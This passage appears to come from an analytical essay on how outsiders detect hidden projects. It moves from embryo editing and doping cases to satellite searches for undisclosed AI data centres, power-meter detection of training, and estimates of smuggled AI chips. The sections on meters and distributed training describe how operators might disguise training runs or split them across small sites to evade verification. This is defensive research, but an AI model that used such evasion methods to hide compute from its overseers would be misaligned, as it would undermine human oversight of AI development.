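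Regalado's discovery probably brought the news forward by weeks rather than years. The Associated Press's *Gene-edited babies in China* recounts that the agency had received a tip about three weeks before it published. He Jiankui and Ferrell had also planned to announce the births a month or two after the summit. A scientist who wants credit for being first has to reveal the work eventually, but a military laboratory or a clinic with private customers would have no such reason to register anything.

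Late registration is also too common to be much of a warning sign. *Registration of published randomized trials* pooled earlier surveys and estimated that researchers had registered about half of published randomised trials. In the surveys that checked dates, researchers had registered only 676 of 4,272 trials (16 percent) before starting them. *The scientific chaos phase of the great pandemic* found late registration in 47 percent of early COVID-19 trials on the Chinese registry and 23 percent of those on the main American one.

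Researchers can also change a trial's start date after registering it. *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered* compared versions of registry entries and found 235 of 11,908 trials (2 percent) whose start date had changed, making a late registration look timely. Anyone could check this because the registry kept the old versions. In 2019 a panel of experts proposed that the World Health Organization keep a registry for all gene-editing experiments, and that journals refuse papers about unregistered ones. This would put pressure mainly on scientists who want to publish.

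### A steroid that tests could not see

Anti-doping agencies can look for doping without waiting for a sponsor to come forward, because elite athletes must give urine and blood samples, often without notice, or face a ban. In the early 2000s, however, laboratories mostly searched those samples for drugs they already knew about.

The Bay Area Laboratory Co-operative (BALCO), a small company near San Francisco, officially sold nutritional supplements. Its founder, Victor Conte, also supplied leading athletes with tetrahydrogestrinone (THG), a steroid that an Illinois chemist, Patrick Arnold, had made for athletes. No drug company had ever sold THG, so testing laboratories had no sample to compare it with, and it tended to break down when they prepared urine for the standard steroid test.

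In June 2003 a sprint coach, Trevor Graham, telephoned the US Anti-Doping Agency anonymously and then sent it a used syringe. The agency passed the residue to Don Catlin's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. *Tetrahydrogestrinone* (Catlin, Sekera and colleagues, 2004) describes how the laboratory analysed the residue with a gentler method that left the molecule intact. Its structure resembled two known steroids, gestrinone and trenbolone. The laboratory then made the suspected compound from gestrinone, confirmed that it matched the residue, and developed a urine test for it.

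The agency kept this quiet while laboratories retested stored samples. Four American athletes and the British sprinter Dwain Chambers tested positive. Stored samples greatly help outsiders, because a drug that tests miss today may be detectable after the next tip.

Jeff Novitzky, a federal tax investigator, had separately been searching BALCO's rubbish since 2002, so the company might have been caught without the syringe. But he was building a criminal case, and developing the urine test required a sample of the drug. Conte pleaded guilty in 2005 and served four months in prison.

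Marion Jones, who won five medals at the 2000 Olympics, admitted in 2007 that she had used the steroid. Her lawyers had pointed to about 160 drug tests she had passed, but passing a test many times is no better evidence of innocence than passing it once if the test cannot detect the drug.

Graham had trained some of the athletes involved and was later convicted of lying to federal investigators about his dealings with a steroid supplier. His motives mattered less than those of Curveball, the fabricator in the Iraq case, because Catlin could test the contents of the syringe without trusting Graham.

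### Russia's protected athletes

BALCO hid a drug from the laboratories. In Russia, the laboratory itself was part of the scheme.

Vitaly Stepanov worked for Russia's anti-doping agency and came to believe that it was helping athletes to cheat. In 2010 he began writing to the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sets the anti-doping rules for international sport but then lacked clear powers to investigate. His wife Yuliya, an 800-metre runner who had also doped, secretly recorded coaches, officials and other athletes. A WADA investigator eventually put the couple in touch with Hajo Seppelt, a German journalist. The broadcaster ARD showed his documentary in December 2014, more than four years after Stepanov's first warning.

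A WADA commission confirmed much of the story in November 2015. It reported that Grigory Rodchenkov, the head of Moscow's testing laboratory, had ordered the destruction of 1,417 samples shortly before a WADA visit. Rodchenkov left for the United States and, like the defectors from the Soviet weapons programme, described a scheme he had helped run. He told The New York Times in May 2016 that at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, his staff and the Russian security service had secretly replaced athletes' urine with clean samples collected months earlier.

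WADA asked a Canadian law professor, Richard McLaren, to check these claims. In two reports, in July and December 2016, he concluded that more than 1,000 Russian athletes in over 30 sports had been involved in or benefited from the scheme between 2011 and 2015. Normally, the Moscow laboratory told the sports ministry about a positive result, and an official decided whether to report or conceal it. The scheme needed a different method at Sochi because foreign experts were working in the laboratory there.

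McLaren had physical evidence as well as the account of Rodchenkov, who had reasons to blame others. McLaren's team found scratches inside the caps of supposedly tamper-proof bottles, and salt levels impossible in a healthy person's urine. Samples from two female ice hockey players contained male DNA.

Russian officials denied that the state had run a doping programme and called Rodchenkov a criminal. President Vladimir Putin accepted in 2017 that the country's anti-doping system had failed, but still denied state involvement. Russian officials could also point to the weakness of the cases against individual athletes, since evidence that a laboratory swapped samples does not establish which athletes knew. In February 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared 28 of 39 Russians whom the International Olympic Committee had punished over Sochi, because it found too little evidence against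 each of them.

Better evidence came from the laboratory's computer records. A whistleblower gave WADA a copy in 2017, and in January 2019 Russia handed over what was supposed to be the same database. WADA compared the two and found that someone had deleted and altered results. It banned Russia from major competitions for four years, which the court later cut to two. The original data also helped sports federations punish more than 200 athletes.

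### Looking for effects instead of drugs

Yuliya Stepanova was banned in 2013 without testing positive for any drug. The case against her was based on the Athlete Biological Passport, a record of an athlete's blood values over several years. Cycling's governing body introduced the passport in 2008, and WADA adopted common rules for it the following year.

Blood doping raises the number of red cells, which carry oxygen. An athlete can do this with a transfusion or with the hormone EPO. Once there are too many red cells, the body makes fewer new ones. One of the passport's measures, the OFF-score, combines these effects:

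OFF-score = H − 60√R

H is the concentration of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, in grams per litre of blood. R is the percentage of red cells that are newly made. An athlete with a haemoglobin of 150 and 1 percent new cells scores 90. If haemoglobin rises to 165 while new cells fall to 0.4 percent, the score increases to about 127, even if no trace of the drug remains in the blood.

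The software compares each result with the range expected from that athlete's earlier ones. It typically flags values that would occur in fewer than 1 in 100 clean athletes. Experts who do not know the athlete's name then consider explanations other than doping, such as illness or training at altitude. Since 2014 a second part of the passport has tracked natural steroids in urine.

The passport benefits from a high base rate. Suppose that 1,500 of 10,000 athletes use blood doping, and that the software flags 30 percent of them and 1 percent of the rest. It would flag 450 dopers and 85 clean athletes, so 84 percent of the flags would be correct. In the screening test for one hidden site among 100,000, only 0.1 percent of the flags were correct, even though the test caught 95 percent of real cases.

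Athletes can still evade the blood passport by taking small doses of EPO. *Current markers of the Athlete Blood Passport do not flag microdose EPO doping* (Ashenden, Gough and colleagues, 2011) reports a study in which ten volunteers took such doses for up to twelve weeks. The passport software flagged none of them, although their total haemoglobin rose by about a tenth.

The passport also doesn't help when the people reading it are corrupt. In 2020 a French court convicted Lamine Diack, a former president of world athletics' governing body, the IAAF, over payments that allowed athletes, most of them Russian, to keep competing even though outsiders had detected their doping from suspicious passports.

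### How many athletes escape

Ulrich, Pope and colleagues (2018), in *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, tried to measure the doping that drug tests miss. They surveyed 1,202 athletes at the 2011 World Championships in Daegu, South Korea, and 965 at the Pan-Arab Games in Doha that year.

Athletes have good reason to lie about doping, so the researchers saw only a yes or no from each one, without knowing which of two questions it answered. Each athlete thought of a birthday, such as a relative's. If it fell in the first ten days of a month, the question was whether the birthday was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the question was whether the athlete had knowingly doped in the past twelve months.

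They could still estimate the total. About two-thirds of athletes should get the doping question, and about half of the others should say yes to the harmless one. If d is the share who doped, then

share answering yes = ⅔ × d + ⅓ × ½.

If nobody had doped, about 17 percent would still have said yes. The published estimate for Daegu is that nearly 44 percent had doped, which corresponds to about 46 percent saying yes.

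| Measure | Daegu | Doha |
|---|---|---|
| Positive drug tests at the event | 0.5% (2 of 440) | 3.6% (24 of 670) |
| Doped in the past year, Ulrich and colleagues | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| Doped in the past year, a second survey method | about 21% | about 11% |

Taken at face value, the Daegu survey found almost ninety times as much doping as the tests did. But the survey covered doping over a whole year, while a urine test can miss a drug that an athlete stopped taking weeks earlier.

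The IAAF had serious reservations about the interpretation of the results, and the paper appeared only about six years after the survey. In 2013, The New York Times had reported lower estimates from an earlier analysis, of 29 percent for Daegu and 45 percent for Doha. The main technical objection is that some athletes may have misunderstood the instructions or tapped an answer without reading.

How much this matters depends on how they answered. Random answers push the estimate towards 50 percent, but about 84 percent of the athletes would have had to answer at random to turn a true rate of 10 percent into 43.6, which is hard to believe. The same error would arise if 29 percent of the athletes had pressed "yes" whatever the question. Dopers who distrusted the promise of anonymity and pressed "no" would have pulled the estimate down.

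*Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) raises more doubt by reporting results from a second survey method, used with other athletes at the same two events. These athletes saw a short list of harmless questions plus the one on doping, and gave only their total number of yeses. Petróczi had also worked on the first survey. The new estimates were much lower, especially for Doha, where the two methods differ by a factor of about five and so cannot both be close to the truth.

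Blood samples offer a check that does not depend on athletes' honesty. Faiss, Saugy and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes*, estimated from passport data that 18 percent of athletes in Daegu had used blood doping. This estimate excludes steroids and other drugs, so the total share of athletes who doped was probably higher. The exact figure remains uncertain, but all three estimates are at least 35 times the share of positive tests.

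### Embryo editing and soldiers since 2018

In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for the illegal practice of medicine. *Human genome editing* reports that two colleagues received lesser sentences. China had no specific crime of implanting an edited embryo until 2021, when it created one with a maximum sentence of seven years. Chinese ethicists had called for better registration and monitoring of such research, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*.

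Many other countries forbid pregnancies with gene-edited embryos. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) found relevant policies in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited the practice, five of them with exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the country's drug regulator from considering applications for trials of such pregnancies. This blocks a legal trial but does not make embryo editing itself a federal crime.

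NPR's *The tech behind genetically modified babies is getting a reboot* (2025) describes how companies have nevertheless taken up the idea. Two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced in 2025 that they would study embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. That November, The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had looked into working abroad, including in the United Arab Emirates. Preventive says it will not attempt a pregnancy unless research shows that the method is safe.

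Both companies have openly announced their aims, and outsiders can follow their hiring and funding. It would be harder to detect a clinic that edited embryos for private clients in a country with loose rules. Neither the clinic nor the parents would have much reason to tell anyone, and an edited child looks like any other. The first evidence would probably come from a former employee.

Claims about soldiers rest on much less evidence. In December 2020 John Ratcliffe, then the US director of national intelligence, wrote in The Wall Street Journal that China had tested members of its armed forces in the hope of producing soldiers with "biologically enhanced capabilities". He published no evidence, and China's Foreign Ministry rejected his article as lies.

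The phrase could cover anything from stimulants to gene editing. Chinese military researchers have published on CRISPR, but *China's Military Biotech Frontier* (Kania and VornDick, 2019) described its use to enhance troops as only hypothetical at that time. Other armed forces study enhancement too. In the same month as Ratcliffe's article, a French military ethics committee publicly approved research on "augmented soldiers", within limits.

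Editing embryos would also be a very slow way to strengthen an army, since a child born in 2020 would not turn 18 until 2038. Drugs or gene therapy for adults would work sooner, but a military hospital could disguise them as ordinary medicine. Monitoring open sources might turn up publications, patents or recruitment notices from such work, but none found so far confirms Ratcliffe's claim.

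## Finding hidden AI data centres

Training a leading AI model requires buildings that are visible in satellite photographs, whereas a clinic can edit an embryo in an ordinary laboratory. The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates the power of its computing equipment at 1,246 megawatts, enough for a city the size of San Diego. Outsiders can easily find sites of this size but have much more trouble finding those below about 10 megawatts. Photographs of a site of any size do not show what its owner is doing with the chips.

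### Why large sites stand out

Almost all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, which the operator has to remove before it damages the equipment. The cooling machinery for a modern AI data centre is usually too big to go inside, so it stands on the roof or around the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* combines this clue with two others: rows of diesel generators, which data centres keep in case the power fails, and a nearby substation connecting the building to the grid, which almost all data centres have. A building with all three features is probably a data centre, though a factory may have one of them.

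Construction gives earlier warning. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that the largest sites take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of power. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are taken often enough to show when builders clear the land and put up the walls, though they are too coarse to show a cooling fan.

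Data centre owners in the United States also normally need an air quality permit, because diesel generators pollute the air. The application often states the number and power of the planned generators, and some applications include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. These rules help outsiders in much the same way as a nuclear declaration, although legislators wrote them to protect the air. Many local governments do not put the documents online, and practice varies even more between countries.

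### From a news story to a compute estimate

Epoch AI's analysts usually begin with a tip from a company announcement, news report, commercial database or social media post. They sometimes find one site while looking for another. When they searched a business park in New Albany, Ohio, for Meta's Prometheus data centre, they also found sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

The next step is to find the exact site. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the analysts searched satellite images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. Analysts can recognise a site this way only if they know what to look for, and those who studied Iraq's Tarmiya plant did not.

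The analysts then buy sharper images, in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less, and count the cooling units and the fans on each one. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI has worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas turn this into power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

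total power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the maximum power the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the site's total power to its IT power. Unless they have better information, the analysts assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

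One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The cooling model gives the towers a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists their water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to almost the same capacity, about 212 megawatts. Cooling capacity lies somewhere between IT power and total power. If total power is 1.2 times IT power, the building's IT power must be between about 175 and 210 megawatts.

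The last step is to estimate the compute:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overheads)

The other parts of each server and the network that connects the servers also use power. For many chips, these overheads multiply the power needed per chip by about 1.74. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power and 1,000-watt chips could therefore power about 57,000 chips. If each chip performed like two H100s, the site would have the computing power of about 115,000 H100s.

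Analysts rarely know which chips a building contains, so they usually infer the type from what its owner was buying about three months before the building opened. Getting the chip type wrong can matter more than miscounting a fan, because compute per megawatt varies so much between chips. The figures below come from the Epoch AI database and its pages on individual sites, *Google Omaha* and *Huawei Horinger*.

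| Site | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, United States | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | about 1,180 |
| Google Omaha, United States | 237 | 199,000 | about 840 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 170 | 81,000 | about 480 |

Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much analysts can learn about a site in China. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, after an official ceremony. An image from 11 June 2025 showed coloured streaks over some of the cooling fans of the first finished building. Moving objects leave such streaks because many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so Epoch AI concluded that the fans were turning and the building was running. In March 2026 there was water vapour above the building's cooling towers, and in May cars were parked outside another building whose fans were turning. By August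 three buildings were running. Part of the campus never received cooling on the scale that AI needs.

Land clearing began about twenty months before the first building opened, which would have given outsiders useful warning if Huawei had been breaking an agreement. But Huawei was not hiding the site, and local officials announced its progress.

### How accurate and how complete

The product specifications suggest that a unit's true cooling capacity could be as much as twice or as little as half the model's figure. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's predictions were closer than that, at between 77 and 118 percent of the other figure. But the analysts had adjusted the model using some of those same figures, so it would probably be less accurate on new sites. They expect 80 percent of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

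The worst errors come from misreading the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook a kind of air-cooled condenser for cooling towers, and their model's estimate came out at 1.5 gigawatts. They corrected it after realising that this was far too high for a building of that size. A second source is the best protection against such mistakes. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the analysts had six estimates ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

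Other researchers can repeat Epoch AI's arithmetic, but may find its analysis of satellite images harder to reproduce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images.

The database has grown quickly. In November 2025 it covered 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 15 percent of the world's AI compute. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The latest count is 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent.

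The other half should not be assumed to be hidden, because the analysts start with the largest sites, cover the United States more thoroughly than other countries, and leave out most data centres that opened before 2024. They acknowledge that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could together contain a lot of compute. Even large sites can be hard to measure. Amazon's standard data centre, for example, can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

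A site usually enters the database because somebody has mentioned it in public. The database is therefore strong evidence that outsiders can measure a big data centre once they know roughly where it is, but much weaker evidence that they would find one nobody had mentioned.

### Searching without a tip

To find a site that nobody has mentioned, outsiders would have to examine images of every plausible building, which is too much work to do by eye. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published software that identifies data centres in satellite images of buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university's cluster.

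As with North Korea's six nuclear tests, a perfect score on a small sample leaves room for many misses. The same calculation gives the highest miss rate at which the software would still find every large site one time in twenty:

| Large sites tested, all found | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Koopmanschap and Barten do not state how many large sites were in the sample. The four misses are also weak evidence of a sharp limit at 10 megawatts, because software that finds half of all small data centres would miss all four one time in sixteen.

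They do not give a false-alarm rate either. Without one, we cannot judge the search, because software that flagged every building would also find every data centre. As the base-rate calculation showed, false alarms would far outnumber the few real cases even at a low rate, so analysts would need a second clue, such as a permit or a power connection.

Another reason for caution is that Clymer could test the software only on known data centres, and few of their owners had any reason to disguise them. A deliberately hidden one might look quite different.

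### Where the signs fade

Koopmanschap and Barten used this result, along with data on cooling equipment and power use, to estimate how detection changes with a data centre's size. The costs in the table are rough estimates based on the power figures and Epoch AI's estimate that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including the chips.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Rough cost | Typical cooling | If nobody hides it | If somebody hides it |
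|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | $3.8 billion | Large cooling towers or chiller plants | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but outsiders cannot rule it out |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | $380 million | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable | Outsiders cannot rule it out |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | $38 million | Air-cooled chillers | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
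| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | $4 million | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive outside sign | No distinctive outside sign |

Cooling towers can reveal a large data centre because they look out of place on a small building. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. Smaller data centres are harder to detect this way because cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and below that data centres use the same cooling equipment as other buildings.

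If every 10-megawatt data centre had a cooling tower, seeing a tower on a small building would multiply the odds that the building was a data centre by about 33 (100 percent divided by the 3 percent of other small buildings that have one). On a large building, it would multiply the odds by little more than 2. Even among small buildings, 30,000 in every million have a tower but aren't data centres, so the small size of the building and the unusual size of the towers also matter.

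A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents would probably use air-cooled chillers, which hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have. One with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container and uses the same kind of air conditioning as 43 percent of American commercial buildings. Drones and aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but these don't help much when the cooling equipment is ordinary. The aircraft and drones also need permission to fly over the country, or have to do so secretly.

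Electricity records are also more useful for finding large data centres than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had only 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A 0.1-megawatt site uses no more power than a medium-sized business, of which there are millions. Most outsiders cannot see these records, and a utility may not want to expose a project that its own government is running.

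Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on a single open analysis, by Clymer. That analysis suggests that sites of that size can be detected, but not that smaller ones are undetectable. With more effort, researchers might find some smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods.

Estimates for concealed sites are much less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten can set only a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, based on the number of chips with no known owner. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider a state more likely to use an underground or disguised site on land than the undersea site some people have suggested, mainly because large training runs need frequent hands-on repairs.

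### What a power meter can show

An agreement might forbid training at a site but allow inference (answering users' requests with an existing model). *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examined whether a meter on the incoming power cable could distinguish training from inference without relying on the owner's honesty.

The power draw of a large training run rises and falls about once a second. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time, which takes a lot of power, then exchange their results, which takes less. Inference doesn't follow this cycle, because users' requests arrive at different times and take different amounts of work.

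The rhythm also drifts, for example when one slow chip holds up all the others, so it is not enough to look for a single fixed frequency. The researchers' software divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping slices of 16 seconds each. In every slice it measures how strongly each frequency stands out from the typical level. It then finds the path through the slices with the highest score:

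score = (total contrast along the path − total size of the frequency jumps) ÷ number of slices

Contrast is the logarithm of how many times stronger a frequency is than the typical one, and a jump of one-sixteenth of a hertz subtracts one point. A real rhythm scores well because it stays strong while its frequency changes slowly. Random noise has strong frequencies too, but the software has to jump between them, and each jump lowers the score. The researchers set the alarm at a score of about 0.91, which 1 percent of pure inference recordings exceed.

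The test used simulated recordings, with 200 in each group. The main job took up 90 percent of the computing load, and smaller training jobs ran in the background. When the operator was not trying to hide anything, the software detected at least 96 percent of the training runs. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent when the rhythm was steady, but only 23 percent with moderate drift. The meter can be simple, but it has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent.

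With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, testing each of the 288 five-minute periods in a day separately would produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. The researchers therefore combine the results over time and raise an alarm only when enough evidence has built up. They designed this combined test so that an innocent site should have at most a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, however long the meter runs. In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, the test raised three false alarms.

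The researchers also simulated operators who knew how the detector worked and tried to disguise their training in eight ways. Only extreme versions of one method hid a large share of the training, up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods. The combined test caught 87 percent of those runs within a day, but watching for longer would not have helped it catch about an eighth of them. In small experiments with a real language model, this disguise required 93 percent more compute to reach the same result.

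The bigger weakness is that loads other than training can have the same rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five of them, including a repetitive computing job unrelated to AI, a power controller that switches back and forth, and user requests that arrive in regular waves. Three detection rules, set to a false-alarm rate of 1 percent on ordinary inference, classified all five as training in at least 97 percent of recordings. An alarm from the meter is thus strong evidence of a regular cycle, but the inspector still has to find out what is causing it. Inspectors could keep a list of harmless rhythms at each site, but they would need access to the equipment to compile it.

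None of these results comes from a working data centre. The simulated training follows published measurements of power use, but the researchers had to build their own model of inference and have not checked it against real recordings. They also left out equipment that smooths a site's power use, which some operators may install simply to protect the grid. At sites with this equipment, inspectors would need to put the meter closer to the chips.

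Even a perfect meter would not reveal a hidden site, because someone must first know about the building and have the right to install the meter. The IAEA's seals and cameras have the same limitation.

### Training spread across many sites

The size limits assume that the forbidden compute is in one place. A sponsor might instead split a training run among many small sites connected by the internet, and researchers disagree about whether this would defeat detection.

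Those who are worried can point to newer training methods. Training used to need very fast connections between all the chips, but these methods exchange data much less often. In May 2025 the company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, which it made by further training an existing 32-billion-parameter model on computers contributed from around the world. That run used far less compute than training the leading models of the time did, so it shows that the method works but not that it works at the largest scale. Koopmanschap and Barten list low-bandwidth training among the trends that make compute limits harder to enforce, along with the falling amount of compute that a dangerous model needs.

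A hundred sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each would have as much compute as one site with 100,000, but none would look unusual from above. A meter might also work less well. In one simulation, Kimpson and colleagues detected training without a tight common rhythm in 47 to 100 percent of recordings, depending on the detection rule.

On the other side, a sponsor who divides a project also gives outsiders more chances to find part of it. If each of n sites has an independent chance p of discovery, the chance that outsiders find at least one is

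1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of 100 sites has a 3 percent chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one is 95 percent. At 1 percent each it falls to 63 percent, and at 0.1 percent to about 10 percent. A high chance of detection therefore depends on each small site leaving some trace that outsiders could notice. The calculation also assumes that the chances are independent. If all the sites look the same, a satellite search that misses one will probably miss the rest, whereas the chances of detection through a hundred landlords or a hundred groups of technicians are closer to independent.

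A hidden data centre would need people on site to make repairs. Teague and colleagues cite figures showing that Meta's 2024 training of Llama 3, on 16,384 H100s, was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a site with 1,000 H100s would have an interruption about every two days. Engineers can fix some of these problems remotely, but others require someone to reseat a cable or replace a part. This would increase the number of employees who know about the project and could report it.

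Splitting the project across smaller sites does not reduce the number of chips the sponsor has to buy. Koopmanschap and Barten expect controls on the chip supply to stay effective as sites shrink, because only a few companies can make the chips and inspectors could track each one from the factory.

Satellite searches have little chance of finding a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents. Hiding would be harder for a project that wants to compete with the largest data centres, since matching Colossus 2 would take about 1,475 such sites. Whether a smaller project stayed hidden would depend largely on whether finding one site led investigators to the others. They would need shared suppliers, payments or employees to connect the sites, because one room full of chips looks much like any other small data centre.

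## Counting smuggled AI chips and hidden chip-making

A hidden data centre needs chips, and very few companies can supply them, so outsiders who cannot find the building may still notice that chips are missing. Nuclear inspectors do similar accounting for nuclear material, but nobody is obliged to keep such accounts for chips.

The smuggling of AI chips into China is the best test so far of how well outsiders can count hidden chips. In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to export its most advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it widened the restrictions. Buyers in China have since obtained large numbers of restricted chips through intermediaries in other countries.

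### What the production figures show

Nvidia designs most AI chips but doesn't manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the world's most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins each one to its memory. Only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to work because production depends on so few companies. They also think a secret factory could not currently make competitive AI chips.

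Outsiders can estimate production fairly well, but they know less about where the chips go. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Epoch AI's researchers could trace 15.7 million to a named company. They attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some known and some not. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

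A million chips is about 5 percent of the total, similar to the IAEA's margin of error in South Africa.

Knowing who owns chips doesn't show where they are, either. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025. When Nvidia inventoried Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or with another customer.

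### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling through 2025 in two ways. The first starts with chips that US indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nine-tenths of that total, with 141,000 from a scheme involving the server maker Supermicro and 111,000 from Megaspeed.

Some of those chips may never have reached China, and other smugglers have presumably escaped notice. The estimate has to allow for both:

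total smuggled = alleged amount × share of it that is real ÷ share of smuggling that outsiders detect

Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro chips reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. A rough calculation using the middle of each range reduces the 282,000 to about 190,000. Epoch AI also assumes that about 80 percent of what the reports allege is accurate, which leaves about 150,000. If outsiders detect a quarter of all smuggling, the total is about 610,000. Epoch AI instead ran the calculation many times with values drawn at random from each range, and got a median of about 530,000.

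The detection rate matters most, and nobody has measured it for chips. Epoch AI bases its figure on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also find earlier shipments in the records. The lower end of its range is 10 percent, and the upper end is 80 percent in the main text but 60 percent in a note.

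| Share of smuggling that outsiders detect | Total by the rough calculation (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's second method starts with the sellers in China. Selling these chips is legal there, so dealers can advertise. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of sellers by a range for annual sales per seller, then added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. This gave a median estimate of 700,000.

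Epoch AI averaged the two sets of results to reach its overall median of 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's AI compute would come from smuggled chips.

The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because both draw on some of the same press investigations and probably count some of the same chips. Averaging the two estimates also narrows the range, which is justified only if the methods' errors are largely separate.

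Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true total is above 300,000. That seems slightly too confident, because without Megaspeed the allegations add up to only about 170,000. The evidence for large-scale smuggling is strong, but the 660,000 figure depends heavily on one missing inventory and a detection rate taken from other crimes.

### Why an earlier estimate was so much lower

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI's figure differs mostly because it also covers 2025 and adjusts for chip performance. The medians below come from Epoch AI's comparison, which puts Grunewald and Fist's estimate at 136,000.

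| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

The two figures for 2024 are close. Epoch AI assumed that more of that year's chips were H100s and fewer were older A100s. In 2025 smugglers switched to Nvidia's much faster Blackwell chips, so compute grew more quickly than the number of chips.

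Epoch AI borrowed much of its second method from Grunewald and Fist, so the similar results for 2024 are not independent confirmation. They assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The geometric means of those ranges are about 75 sellers, each selling 130 chips a month, or 117,000 chips a year in total.

They considered a second route, in which smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad and send some of their chips to China. They gave only a 20 percent chance that smugglers were using this route on a large scale in 2024. If the allegations against Megaspeed are true, that estimate may have been too low.

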